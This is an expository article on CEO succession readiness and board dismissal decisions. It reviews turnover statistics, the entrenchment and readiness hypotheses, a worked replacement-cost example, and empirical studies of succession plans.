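# Succession readiness and the power to dismiss a leader

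## Why a power to dismiss may go unused

Succession readiness is an organisation's ability to put an acceptable new leader in charge immediately when the current one leaves. It matters when a chief executive falls ill or takes another job, and it also affects whether a board can dismiss one.

A chief executive runs a company from day to day, and a board of directors oversees the chief executive on behalf of the shareholders. Jagannathan (1996), in *Internal Control Mechanisms and Forced CEO Turnover*, lists the board's tasks as setting goals, judging whether managers have met them, paying managers accordingly and promptly removing those who perform poorly. In most American companies, the directors can vote to remove the chief executive at any time. The employment contract cannot prevent the removal, though it may require the company to pay a large sum afterwards.

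A board may have the power to dismiss a leader but be unable to use it. As soon as the leader is gone, somebody has to settle disputes over money, answer to lenders and keep the senior staff from leaving. Directors who don't know who would do this may reasonably decide to keep a leader they think is poor. Even if they win a vote to dismiss the leader, the decision may not last. The directors of the AI company OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

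### How a board removes a chief executive

Boards seldom announce a dismissal as one. The directors commonly decide in private, negotiate terms and let the chief executive resign. Employment agreements usually distinguish dismissal "for cause", which means fraud, dishonesty or some other listed misconduct, from dismissal "without cause", which covers nearly everything else, including bad results. Proving cause is hard and invites a lawsuit, so boards attempt it only in blatant cases, according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). (exechange is a research firm that tracks departures at the 3,000 largest listed companies in the United States.)

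A listed American company must report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, within four business days. The company must give the date, but it must give a reason only if the chief executive also sits on the board and either leaves it over a disagreement or is removed from it for cause. About 31% of the announcements that exechange collected between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason.

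In August 2024 the coffee chain Starbucks followed the usual form when it announced that Laxman Narasimhan, its chief executive for 17 months, was "stepping down" with immediate effect and that Brian Niccol, then head of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would replace him. The announcement gave no explicit reason. In a filing the next day, the company called the departure a termination "without cause". Researchers classify such a case as forced turnover, or dismissal, which means that the board ordered or pressed for the departure, as far as public reports show.

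Starbucks had found its next chief executive before it announced that the last one was leaving. A ready successor, in the strict sense, is a named person who is able and willing to take over at once and whom the board, the staff and the main partners would accept. An heir apparent, the executive whom most people expect to come next, may not meet this standard, because they may need two more years of preparation or be loyal enough to the incumbent to refuse the job. Heirs apparent are often chief operating officers or presidents. People from those two jobs filled 48% of the chief-executive vacancies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart, a search firm cited by Umoh (2026) in *Companies are cycling through CEOs—and replacing them with first-timers*.

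A board with no permanent replacement ready can appoint an interim chief executive to run the organisation until it chooses one. Andrew Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas told Fortune (2024) that the appointment can serve as a trial run, and that replacing an interim head is much less disruptive if things go badly. Some boards also have an emergency succession plan, which sets out who takes charge, and with what powers, if the post suddenly falls vacant. The advisers Frost (2025) interviewed for the boardroom publication *Agenda* told directors to have such a plan before they fire anybody.

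### How often boards dismiss

Around 3% of large American companies dismiss their chief executive in a given year. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, counted 879 forced departures in 27,708 CEO-years (each is one chief executive's year in office) between 1993 and 2010, or 3.2%. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found a rate of about 2% at the largest companies in data going back to 1970, according to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. Departures for any reason, including takeovers and bankruptcies, are far more common. Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, put them at 14.9% a year from 1992 to 2005.

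Bad results raise the chance of dismissal by less than one might expect. Economists call the size of this effect turnover-performance sensitivity. In the earlier studies that Jenter and Lewellen review, a company in the worst tenth for performance was only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to dismiss its chief executive in a given year than a company in the best tenth. The consulting firm Booz, which surveyed the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, similarly concluded in strategy+business that even the worst-performing chief executives were unlikely to be forced out in the short term.

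The rate has risen in recent years. In 2017 exechange recorded 48 forced exits, or roughly 1.6% of 3,000 companies, and in 2024 it recorded 134, or roughly 4.5%. Over the same period, forced exits rose from 18.7% of all departures to a record 41.6%, then slipped to 39.8% in 2025. Starting the comparison in 2017 exaggerates the rise, because that year was the lowest in the series. Over all nine years, exechange's figures imply that about 3.3% of companies dismissed a chief executive each year, very close to the older academic estimate.

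The search firm Russell Reynolds Associates counts all CEO departures, forced or not, from companies in major stock indices around the world. Its *Record number of CEOs left their roles in 2024* (2025) reports 202 departures in 2024, and *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) reports 234 in 2025. Departures then fell to 101 in the first half of 2026, from 118 a year earlier, according to a later edition of the index (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026). This was the lowest first-half total in its nine years of data. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July CEO Exits Fall; Rate of New Women CEOs Climb* (2026) shows a 23% fall over the first seven months of the year in a wider American count. Neither series separates dismissals from retirements, so dismissals may have fallen by more or less than total departures.

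### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. A newspaper may report forced exits as a share of departures, while an economist reports them as a share of companies, and the first number is always much larger. The table gives both, and several of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Companies and period | Forced exits per year, as a share of companies | Forced exits as a share of departures |
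|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Large US companies, 1970–2006 | about 2% | 17% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | Large, medium and small US listed companies, 1993–2010 | 3.2% | 27% |
| Booz survey in strategy+business | 2,500 largest listed companies worldwide, 2006 | 4.6% | 32% |
| exechange | 3,000 largest US listed companies, 2017 | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| exechange | The same, 2024 | 4.5% | 41.6% |

The figures in the last column are hard to compare because Booz counted chief executives who lost their posts in mergers as departures, and exechange does not. According to the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR, Booz found that 6.6% of companies had a regular succession in 2006 and 4.6% had a forced one. Without the mergers, forced exits therefore made up about 41% of departures that year, almost exactly exechange's "record" for 2024. The two firms cover different companies and judge cases differently, so the match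 may be partly luck, but it is a reason to doubt that the recent level is unprecedented.

Deciding which departures were forced is harder. Many economists use Robert Parrino's 1997 rule, which relies on press reports, the length of notice and the chief executive's age. The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) also uses age, counting a departure as a dismissal only if the chief executive is under 64 and other conditions are met. Such rules miss a 65-year-old chief executive whom the directors persuade to retire. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures coded as voluntary were twice as frequent among the worst-performing companies as among the best, at 13.7% a year against 6.8%. This difference is hard to explain if all of those chief executives chose to leave.

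They instead dropped the classification, took the departure rate at companies with excellent results as normal, and attributed any excess at weaker companies to performance. By this method, 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened if results had been good, whereas earlier studies had classified 13% to 21% as forced. The new figure includes people who chose to leave after a bad run, so it is not a count of dismissals alone, but it does suggest that the true dismissal rate is somewhat above 3%.

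exechange grades each departure from 0 to 10 on what it calls the Push-out Score, and treats 8 or more as forced. Larcker, Tayan and Watts (2022), in *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?*, found the scores spread fairly evenly along the scale, which means that a large number of departures sit somewhere between a retirement and a firing. The score has a particular weakness for the study of readiness. One of its nine criteria is trouble with the succession, such as an unclear plan or a successor from outside. A company with nobody ready is thus more likely to appear in the data as one that dismissed its leader, even if the leader simply left. Anyone who used these scores to ask whether missing successors prevent dismissals would start with a bias towards the answer no. Share-price performance is another of the criteria, so part of any link between poor returns and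 high scores comes from the scoring itself.

Choices like these can change conclusions as well as totals. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) published an open dataset of reasons for departure and compared it with three existing datasets to see how the differences affect findings about performance and dismissal.

### The readiness hypothesis and its rivals

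The readiness hypothesis is that boards keep leaders they would otherwise remove because no acceptable successor is available. It implies that when a board has a settled low opinion of its chief executive, gaining a ready successor should make dismissal more likely if that opinion and the directors' independence do not change. Dismissals should also follow poor results more closely at companies with a ready successor, and some boards should dismiss the incumbent soon after a good candidate appears, without any new bad news about the incumbent.

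There is some evidence that many boards are unprepared. exechange's *Press citations* includes a count of 1,940 departures from 2017 to September 2023. In 244 of them, the chief executive left unexpectedly and the company could not name a permanent successor. Zillman (2026), in *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine*, reports that 19 S&P 1500 companies appointed a chief executive from their own board in 2025, which Spencer Stuart reads as a sign that some were not ready. O'Kelley and Combe see similar appointments in 2026 as possible evidence of planning, since a director may already know the company and have run another one. These figures cover only companies whose leader has left, so they omit the case the hypothesis is about, in which a board keeps a poor chief executive because it has no successor.

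Entrenchment, the best-known rival explanation, is protection from dismissal that serves the leader and not the owners, for example through a board full of the chief executive's friends. Taylor thought it the main reason why boards behave as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. If entrenchment is the reason, dismissals should depend on who sits on the board and who owns the shares, and a ready successor should make little difference. Jagannathan's study of 94 forced departures partly fits this. Companies removed poor performers sooner when they had more independent directors, when those directors owned more shares and when somebody other than the chief executive chaired the board.

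A second rival explanation is that boards learn slowly, because profits are noisy and directors may need years to tell a bad leader from bad luck. Jenter and Lewellen reject the simplest version of this explanation, in which boards act only once evidence has piled up and each new result matters less as a chief executive's record grows longer. They found that departures responded mainly to the last three or four years of performance, and that boards' sensitivity to new results hardly declined during the first ten years of tenure. They allow for a version in which a leader's ability, or fit with the company, changes over time.

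Directors may also fear for their own reputations, because a dismissal can look like an admission that they chose badly. If so, the directors who made the appointment should hesitate longer than those who joined the board later. But concern for reputation can also encourage dismissal. Taylor estimated that entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, and suggested that well-known directors might be more willing to fire a chief executive in bad times because the public is watching.

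The last possibility is that few leaders deserve dismissal. Perhaps boards choose with some care, the worst appointments already end early, and the leaders a stricter board would remove are only a little below average. If so, extra dismissals should bring little improvement, whether or not a successor is ready. The evidence is mixed. Jagannathan found no short-term gain in operating performance after forced departures, but an earlier study he cites, by Denis and Denis, did.

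These explanations can all be true of the same company, and they can affect one another, which makes them hard to test. A chief executive who wants to stay can drive off promising deputies, so entrenchment can itself cause the lack of a successor. Succession planning may also affect what directors know. *Changing of the Guards*, a study of public companies, found that those with succession plans learned faster about their chief executive's ability and had less uncertainty around successions. If such companies also dismiss more readily, the reason could be the available successor or the better information. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs cases where a successor became available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to the incumbent's power or the board's opinion of the incumbent.

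## How a successor's readiness changes the decision

In the usual economic account, a board judges the chief executive's ability from results and other information, and may dismiss them if it expects a replacement to be better. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) calls this the most common theory of the subject. The theory leaves out the expense and disruption of changing leaders, which are what a successor's readiness mostly affects.

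### Comparing the incumbent with a successor

Let K be the value of the company to its owners if the board keeps the incumbent, and S its value under a sound successor who is already at work. Between the two leaders there is a gap of w weeks, and each week costs the company c in delayed decisions, lost staff and lost business. There is also a probability p that the new appointment fails, and a failure costs L. The owners gain from a dismissal if

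S − (w × c) − (p × L) > K

The two subtracted terms make up the replacement cost, R, which in a fuller version would also include severance pay and search fees. Dismissal benefits the owners only when the incumbent falls short of a sound successor by more than R, so a board acting purely for the owners will tolerate any shortfall up to R.

In this invented example, the incumbent is worth $1,000 million to the company, and a sound successor would be worth $1,100 million. Each week without a leader costs $3 million, and a failed appointment costs $200 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

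| | No successor ready | Successor ready |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap (w) | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cost of the gap (w × c) | 78 | 6 |
| Chance that the appointment fails (p) | 30% | 15% |
| Expected cost of failure (p × L) | 60 | 30 |
| Replacement cost, or tolerated shortfall (R) | 138 | 36 |
| Value after a dismissal (S − R) | 962 | 1,064 |
| Better choice when the incumbent is worth 1,000 | Keep | Dismiss |

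The directors should keep the incumbent in one column and dismiss in the other, even though the incumbent is equally poor and the directors are equally loyal to the owners in both. With these numbers, a shorter gap matters more than a lower chance of failure. A two-week gap with a 30% chance of failure would leave 1,034, enough to justify dismissal, while a 26-week gap with a 15% chance of failure would leave 992, which is too little. The chance of failure would matter more at a company that runs smoothly without a leader but could not survive a bad one.

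There is some evidence that preparation lowers the replacement cost at real companies. In *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, Celentano and Mello (2024) compared dismissals at American companies that had and had not disclosed a succession plan. Profit as a percentage of assets, relative to the industry, fell in the year of the dismissal by 1.7 percentage points at companies with a plan and by 2.6 points at the others. Profits then stayed significantly below the industry's for one year at companies with a plan and for five years at those without one. The companies with plans were more than twice as large on average, and Celentano and Mello do not claim that the plans caused the whole difference.

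### What readiness is worth in an ordinary year

A ready successor gives the board an option, a right it can use or leave unused. When the board in the example needs that option, it ends up with $1,064 million if a successor is ready. If not, it keeps its incumbent and has $1,000 million, so the option is worth $64 million. If such a need arises in 5% of years, readiness is worth 5% of that, or $3.2 million a year. The company could spend up to that amount each year on training a deputy and persuading them to stay.

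The gain from readiness depends on the incumbent's worth. If the incumbent is worth 1,064 or more, readiness adds nothing, because neither board would dismiss. If the incumbent is worth less than 962, both boards would dismiss, and readiness saves the full 102 difference in replacement cost. It also saves 102 if the chief executive dies or resigns, since the board then has no incumbent to keep. A company that values readiness only for emergencies or only for dismissals therefore undervalues it.

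### An incumbent who knows the threshold

So far the incumbent's performance has been fixed. Suppose instead that the incumbent could make the company worth 1,080 but prefers to buy other businesses to make the job bigger, which lowers the company's value to 970. An unready board will tolerate this because dismissal would leave the owners with 962. The directors can threaten dismissal, but the incumbent has no reason to believe them, since carrying out the threat would cost the owners 8. Economists call a threat credible when the other side believes it because the threatener would gain by carrying it out when the time came.

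When a successor is ready, dismissing the incumbent would leave the company worth 1,064, so the threat of dismissal becomes credible. An incumbent who wants to stay must give up enough of the acquisitions to keep the company's value at or above that level. The owners then gain at least 94 without dismissing anyone. This pressure applies every year, so it could be worth much more than the $3.2 million calculated above.

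A ready successor makes the board quicker to dismiss an incumbent who cannot do better, but it also leads other incumbents to improve and avoid dismissal. The number of dismissals could therefore rise, fall or stay the same, so it can be a misleading measure of the successor's effect. The effect on conduct also depends on whether the incumbent knows roughly where the threshold for dismissal lies and has some control over results. Some incumbents may respond by driving the successor away or by avoiding worthwhile risks. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Luke Taylor suggested that chief executives might become more cautious if boards dismissed them too quickly.

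Two economists have estimated how far the threat of dismissal can replace pay as an incentive. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, modelled owners who can motivate a chief executive with deferred pay or the risk of dismissal, and fitted the model to chief executives whom American companies appointed between 1993 and 2013. He calculated that large companies with weak governance could cut incentive pay by 30% if replacing a leader cost them only what it costs better-governed companies, while dismissals would rise comparatively little. Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimated that average pay would be 9.1% lower if entrenchment disappeared. Both economists changed a cost in a model and did not observe how chief executives behaved after their companies acquired a successor. Their results therefore support the logic of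 deterrence more than they measure the deterrent effect of a ready deputy.

### Bargaining power and the supply of alternatives

The lack of a successor also gives the incumbent bargaining power. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models a negotiation, open or tacit, in which the existing directors and the chief executive settle who will fill vacant board seats. The chief executive's power in this negotiation comes from how able the directors think he or she is compared with potential successors. Good results raise their estimate of that ability, which lets the chief executive obtain directors who are less independent, and the board then monitors less effectively.

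If the incumbent at the invented company quit with no successor ready, the owners would lose 38, falling from 1,000 to 962. To prevent this, the directors should be willing to concede anything worth up to 38, including a board seat for someone friendly to the incumbent. If a successor were ready, the owners would gain from the departure and the directors would not need to concede anything. An incumbent can therefore turn a temporary lack of successors into lasting protection, because the friendly directors will still be on the board when a good candidate appears. The readiness and entrenchment hypotheses may then describe different stages of the same company's history.

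Management researchers reached a similar view of successors in a different way. Fredrickson, Hambrick and Baumrin argued in 1988 that poor performance alone does not explain dismissals and that boards also weigh the available alternatives. Schepker (2012), in *The Role of Executive Capital and the Market for Alternative Candidates*, explains that a poorly performing company with few candidates may keep its chief executive because a replacement would be disruptive and unlikely to improve much. A company doing tolerably well may dismiss an adequate chief executive because somebody much better has become available, which in the formula raises S and leaves K unchanged.

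In Schepker's account, possible replacements include a chief operating officer, the heads of large divisions, executives at rival companies, and former chief executives on the board who could take over temporarily. He tested several measures of the supply of replacements on 3,648 company-years and found that dismissal was more likely when more executives other than the chief executive sat on the board. That fits the argument, because directors know these executives well and can picture them in the job. But as Schepker notes, executives with board seats can also challenge the chief executive directly, so the result may partly reflect their power as rivals.

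The supply of successors also matters because boards decide by vote. In *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2017), each director has a private and unreliable impression of the chief executive's ability, and a director who votes for dismissal and loses may suffer for it. The outcome depends partly on the cost and probability of finding a good replacement. A visible successor would probably make each director more confident that the others will vote for dismissal, and so less afraid of being outvoted.

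Better knowledge of a deputy can delay a leader's dismissal. In Celentano and Mello's model, a board with very precise information becomes choosier and sometimes waits for a more promising candidate. Over many simulated years, the information still increases dismissals because the board occasionally discovers somebody clearly better than the incumbent. When Celentano and Mello removed the information from the model, the annual dismissal rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%.

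### Taylor's estimate of the cost of dismissal

Companies do not publish their replacement cost, so economists infer it from what boards do. Taylor used structural estimation. He modeled the board's decision and looked for the costs and other values that made the simulated companies behave like real ones.

The board in Taylor's model cannot observe a chief executive's ability directly. It starts with a rough estimate for each new chief executive and revises it every year. Profits relative to the industry give some information about ability, but they are also affected by luck and accounting charges. Taylor therefore included an "additional signal" to represent everything else directors notice, such as how the chief executive spends time, changes in market share, and new projects that have not yet earned anything.

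Models of this kind usually assume that ability and errors follow bell curves. Under this assumption, directors move their estimate of ability a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the way towards what new information suggests, where σ² is the variance of their uncertainty about ability and τ² is the error variance of the information. Noisy information has a large τ², so it hardly changes their estimate. Celentano and Mello's estimates imply that a year of profits removes less than 1% of the variance in a board's first assessment of a new chief executive, while the interviews and training that go with a succession plan remove about 25%. Lyman's estimates imply much faster learning, with roughly 40% of the initial uncertainty left after 15 years.

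Each year the simulated board compares its estimate of the incumbent with what it expects from a new chief executive of uncertain ability, and allows for the cost of the change. Taylor divided this cost into two parts. The real cost, which includes severance, search fees and disruption, reduces profits, so profit data help to estimate it. With this cost alone, the simulated boards dismiss far more than the 2% of chief executives a year that Taylor found in his data. He therefore added a second cost, which he called entrenchment, that only the directors feel and that is large enough to bring the simulated rate down to the actual one. Entrenchment covers the stress of a dismissal and the loss of an ally, but it could equally reflect directors who care little about the owners' money, and Taylor did not separate these explanations.

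Taylor's paper estimates the two costs together at $200 million or more, whereas Knowledge at Wharton gives $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is real costs and $1 billion is entrenchment. The most likely explanation is company size. According to Remesal, Taylor's estimate amounts to about 6% of a company's assets, which is $200 million for a company with assets of $3.3 billion and $1.3 billion for one with nearly $22 billion. Both sizes are common among large American companies, and a few giants pull the average far above the typical firm. In Celentano and Mello's sample, average assets were $19.7 billion and the median was about $2.1 billion. On this reading, $200 million is a cautious figure for a mid-sized company and $1.3 billion is the figure for a company of average size, with entrenchment accounting for roughly three quarters of the cost in both cases.

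Taylor predicts that if entrenchment vanished and nothing else changed, shareholder value would see a one-time rise of 3% and boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year. Annual profitability would increase by only 0.5%. Bad leaders would still do damage before directors recognised them, and the company would pay the real cost of replacement more often. The additional chief executives dismissed would be what Knowledge at Wharton calls "bad but not horrible CEOs".

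A dismissal rate of 13% is far outside the range of the data, and other things would surely change at that rate. Taylor expects that fewer people would want the job. In his summary of the paper, he accepts that shareholders may sensibly allow some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive. The 3% is therefore an estimate of what entrenchment costs after the appointment, and excludes anything shareholders may have gained from it in hiring.

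Later estimates differ a good deal, as the table shows. Remesal used a model to estimate how many departures were due to poor performance, instead of relying on press reports to decide which were forced. His estimate of the dismissal rate was only 1.2%.

| Estimate | Perceived cost, as a share of assets | In dollars | Split between real cost and directors' private cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | about 6% | at least $200 million, or $1.3 billion in Wharton's summary | about one quarter real, three quarters private |
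| Remesal | 3.4% | $64 million for the median company | not separated |
| Celentano and Mello | 8.7% | $187 million for the median company | 2.57% real ($55 million), 6.11% private ($132 million) |

### Whether "entrenchment" includes a lack of successors

Taylor estimated entrenchment as the reluctance to dismiss a chief executive that remains after allowing for slow learning and for the costs that show up in profits. His model assumes that a board that dismisses its chief executive can always find a new one, and that its prospects are the same as any other board's. Some real boards have no successor available, and his estimate of entrenchment would include their reluctance.

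Imagine 100 companies like the one in the example, half of them with a successor ready, and all with directors who care only about the owners. The 50 ready companies dismiss their chief executives, at a replacement cost of 36. The other 50 keep theirs because replacement would cost 138. An economist who studied the dismissals would see only the cost of 36, since the companies facing the higher cost dismissed no one, and would conclude that those companies could also gain 64 by dismissing. To explain why they had not, the economist would have to assume that their directors felt a private cost of at least 64, although they feel none.

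Several findings suggest that something like this happens. Remesal found that small companies with more independent boards had higher replacement costs, although one would expect lower costs if friendly directors were the cause. He suggests that one possible reason is a lack of suitable substitutes. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, found a considerable hidden cost when companies and managers fail to find their best match, which is a fault of the labour market rather than of any one board. Taylor estimated almost no entrenchment at the largest companies. This fits too, since they tend to have more executives who could take over, though their directors' concern for reputation would also explain it.

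Other findings favour entrenchment in the ordinary sense. Celentano and Mello estimated the directors' private cost at 2.7% of assets in companies with many independent directors and 5.3% in companies with few. This cost was also much lower where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. A shortage of candidates would not obviously follow that pattern, although companies with many independent directors may also be larger and better staffed. Lyman found a weaker relationship, with a replacement cost about 15% higher at boards with little independence. Taylor found less entrenchment after 1990, which he attributes to more active shareholders.

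Directors' concern for their own careers may explain more of the remainder. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports research concluding that a forced departure can damage directors' reputations because it can look like a failure to monitor the chief executive. This harm is private to the directors, as Taylor supposed, but it does not depend on friendship with the chief executive. A ready successor might reduce it by making the change look orderly, but might not if outsiders still ask why the directors chose so badly.

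Celentano and Mello come closest to testing whether missing successors explain most of boards' reluctance to dismiss, because their model includes succession plans. Their estimate of the private cost of dismissal was higher than Taylor's as a share of assets, though one might expect it to be lower if missing successors were the main explanation. It was higher because many companies had plans that should have lowered the cost of dismissal, and boards still rarely dismissed. But Celentano and Mello identified plans by searching company filings for phrases such as "succession planning" near "CEO", and a company can publish those words without having anyone able to take over. Their model also assumes that a board can always hire an outsider of average promise and never has to run the company without a chief executive.

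Preparation does affect dismissals in their model. When they removed the savings that a succession plan brings during a turnover, the annual dismissal rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%. That effect is substantial, but much smaller than the rise from 2% to 13% that Taylor predicts from removing entrenchment. Most plausibly, a lack of successors accounts for part of what these economists call entrenchment, and the directors' own interests account for much of the rest. The proportions are unknown because none of these estimates uses a direct record of whether a board had a named person who could have taken over.

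## Whether a ready successor makes dismissal more likely

Companies rarely reveal who could take over immediately, so researchers rely on outward signs that a successor is ready. These include an executive's invitation to join another company's board, a disclosed succession plan, the presence of a president or chief operating officer, and the similarity of companies within an industry.

### Executives with a seat on another company's board

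In *CEOs Under Fire*, Shawn Mobbs (2013) studied American companies from 1997 to 2006. He called executives below the chief executive "talented" insiders if they sat on their own company's board and were also outside directors of another company. The outside seat suggests that people with no stake in the company's internal politics thought well of the executive, and the seat on the company's own board means that its directors have seen the executive at work. Such a person meets much of the definition of a ready successor, though the measure cannot show whether he or she wants the job or could start immediately.

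Boards that included a talented insider dismissed 4.43% of their chief executives a year, compared with 2.86% for boards without one. Mobbs also estimated how the chance of dismissal in a single quarter changes when a company's performance falls from the 75th percentile to the 25th.

| Insiders on the board | Quarterly chance of dismissal, 75th percentile | Quarterly chance of dismissal, 25th percentile | Increase |
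|---|---|---|---|
| At least one talented insider | 1.12% | 1.82% | 0.70 points |
| Other insiders only | 0.59% | 0.65% | 0.06 points |

If those chances held for four quarters, the fall in performance would raise the annual risk from 4.4% to 7.1% at companies with a talented insider, and from 2.3% to only 2.6% at the others. The readiness hypothesis predicts this pattern. Even when results are good, the risk is nearly twice as high at companies with a talented insider as at the others. Schepker's argument about alternatives would explain this difference, since a board may replace an adequate leader when somebody better is available.

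The retailer Home Depot, for example, announced in January 2007 that Robert Nardelli, whose pay had angered shareholders, was leaving as chief executive and that Frank Blake would succeed him at once. Blake had been an executive there since 2002. He was vice chairman of Home Depot's board and an outside director of Southern Company, an electricity utility, so he fits Mobbs's definition. The directors did not have to run a search or appoint an interim head.

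But Blake had become vice chairman only in October 2006, about three months earlier. A board that is losing confidence in its chief executive may promote a likely replacement before it acts. The successor would then be there because dismissal was already likely. This could explain some of the difference between Mobbs's two groups.

The difference could also come from the balance of power inside the company. An entrenched chief executive can keep strong deputies off the board, so a talented insider with a board seat is partly a sign that the chief executive is weak. The insider may also campaign for the job, as Schepker warned about executives with board seats. However, if having a rival on the board makes some incumbents improve, the difference will understate how much the rival matters.

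### Companies with a succession plan

A succession plan is a procedure, so a company can have one without having a successor. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, which grew out of *Changing of the Guards*, examined 3,280 changes of chief executive at S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2010, of which 906 were forced. They searched company filings for succession plans disclosed at least a year before the change and found one for 12.9% of the changes.

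None of the disclosed plans named a candidate or specified how bad results must be before the board would act. First Bancorp's 2010 filing, for example, set out five steps for identifying promising employees, assessing them and coaching them. A bank could complete all five and still have no successor ready. Companies with plans promoted an insider in 78% of cases, the same rate as companies without them.

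When a company with a succession plan changed its chief executive, the departure was 6.6 percentage points less likely to be forced than at a company without one. The estimate allows for the company's size and profits, the chief executive's age and several other differences. An interim appointment was 7.1 points less likely. Cvijanović and colleagues counted any chief executive replaced within a year as interim, so this figure may include some permanent appointments that failed.

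Larger companies, older companies and those with more independent directors disclosed plans more often. Companies whose chief executives had long tenures or large shareholdings disclosed them less often. To make the comparison fairer, Cvijanović and colleagues matched 427 changes at companies with plans to 1,103 in the same industries and years at companies that looked equally likely to have a plan. The gap in forced departures narrowed only slightly, to 5.6 points. This matching cannot account for differences that filings do not show, such as how frankly the directors talk to one another.

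Mobbs found more dismissals where a capable deputy was present, whereas these results seem to show fewer dismissals where a company had prepared for succession. But Cvijanović and colleagues also argue, using evidence from a change in disclosure rules, that boards with succession plans are more willing to remove a chief executive who performs badly.

### The disclosure rule of 2006

From December 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to explain executive pay in more detail, including the performance measures and targets behind bonuses and share awards. Shareholders could then see more easily whether a chief executive had fallen short. Cvijanović and colleagues reasoned that this should change boards' behaviour most at companies without a succession plan, because boards with plans were already prepared to act on poor results.

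The researchers estimated how strongly chief executive turnover depended on company performance in the three years before the rule and the three years after it, separately for companies with and without succession plans. The table converts their estimates into the percentage-point rise in a company's annual chance of dismissing its chief executive after two particular falls in performance.

| Fall in performance | Companies | Before the rule | After the rule |
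|---|---|---|---|
| Share return 50 points lower against the market, over two years | With a plan | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| | Without a plan | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Profit lower by 5% of assets, against the industry | With a plan | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| | Without a plan | −0.2 | 1.1 |

As predicted, the rule made little difference at companies with plans, and sensitivity rose significantly at the others. The claim that planning makes boards readier to dismiss also depends on the difference between the two groups, which Cvijanović and colleagues did not test; they ran separate regressions. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that, before the rule, the gap in profit sensitivity was too large to be chance, but the gap in sensitivity to share returns was smaller than its margin of error. After the rule, companies without plans reacted more strongly to share returns than those with plans.

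The support is also indirect, because the rule changed what shareholders knew about performance but did not supply a successor. If better information allowed companies without succession plans to catch up with those that had them, at least by one measure, they may have lacked information more than candidates. Consistent with this, *Changing of the Guards* found that companies with plans judged their chief executives by more sophisticated measures and relied mainly on company-specific information when they dismissed one. A plan may therefore help a board see that its leader is failing, even if it does not provide a successor.

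Other factors could explain the result. Companies with plans were larger and had more independent boards, so shareholders may already have known a lot about them in 2006. The years after the rule also include the financial crisis, which may have affected the two groups differently.

### Whether the lower share of forced exits is real

Cvijanović and colleagues say they counted a change of chief executive as planned only if the company referred to its succession plan when announcing it. A company that has just dismissed its leader may prefer not to mention a long-standing plan, while a company announcing a retirement has good reason to mention it. If so, some dismissals at companies with plans were counted as unplanned, and planning would seem to prevent dismissals even if it only affected the wording of announcements.

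By a rough calculation from the published totals, the gap would disappear if only about 35 dismissals, slightly more than a quarter of all those at companies with plans, had been put in the wrong group. That many errors are possible. In 2006, 26.9% of companies had disclosed a plan, but only 13.8% of that year's leadership changes counted as planned. If companies with plans replaced their leaders as often as the rest, more than 100 changes seem to be missing from the planned group over the whole period.

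However, another comparison in the same paper suggests that this rule does not fully explain the gap. Forced exits made up 22% of 520 changes at companies with disclosed plans and 29% of 2,623 changes at other companies. The first group has about 100 more changes than the strict rule produced, which is close to what one would expect from counting every change at a company with a plan, whether or not the company mentioned it. The paper also cannot have applied the strict rule throughout, because it lists Citigroup, Sysco and Hershey as planned cases although the filings it cites did not discuss the departure. The paper does not explain why the two counts differ, so this comparison is only moderately reassuring.

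The method of classifying dismissals also causes a bias, which a better count of planned changes would not remove. Cvijanović and colleagues used Robert Parrino's rule, which can treat a retirement as forced if the press did not report it at least six months ahead. Companies that plan well give longer notice, so if two boards pressed their chief executives to leave in the same way, the rule might record a dismissal only at the company that had to rush. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore reflect how much notice companies give of a departure rather than whether the board forced it.

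### Why the two findings can both hold

Mobbs measured dismissals as a share of companies, whereas the 6.6-point gap compares shares of departures. For example, 100 chief executives might leave 1,000 companies without plans in a year, 29 of them forced out. At 1,000 companies with plans, 140 might leave, because retirements happen on time, with 31 of them (22%) forced out. The companies with plans would have a lower share of forced departures but slightly more dismissals.

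This arithmetic shows only that the findings are compatible. The data do not show that chief executives departed more often at companies with succession plans. The matched sample suggests the opposite, since new chief executives at those companies lasted about 11% longer. Cvijanović and colleagues take the longer tenures as a sign that planning produces better appointments. If they are right, a board with a plan would have fewer bad leaders to remove, but could still be quicker than other boards to remove one.

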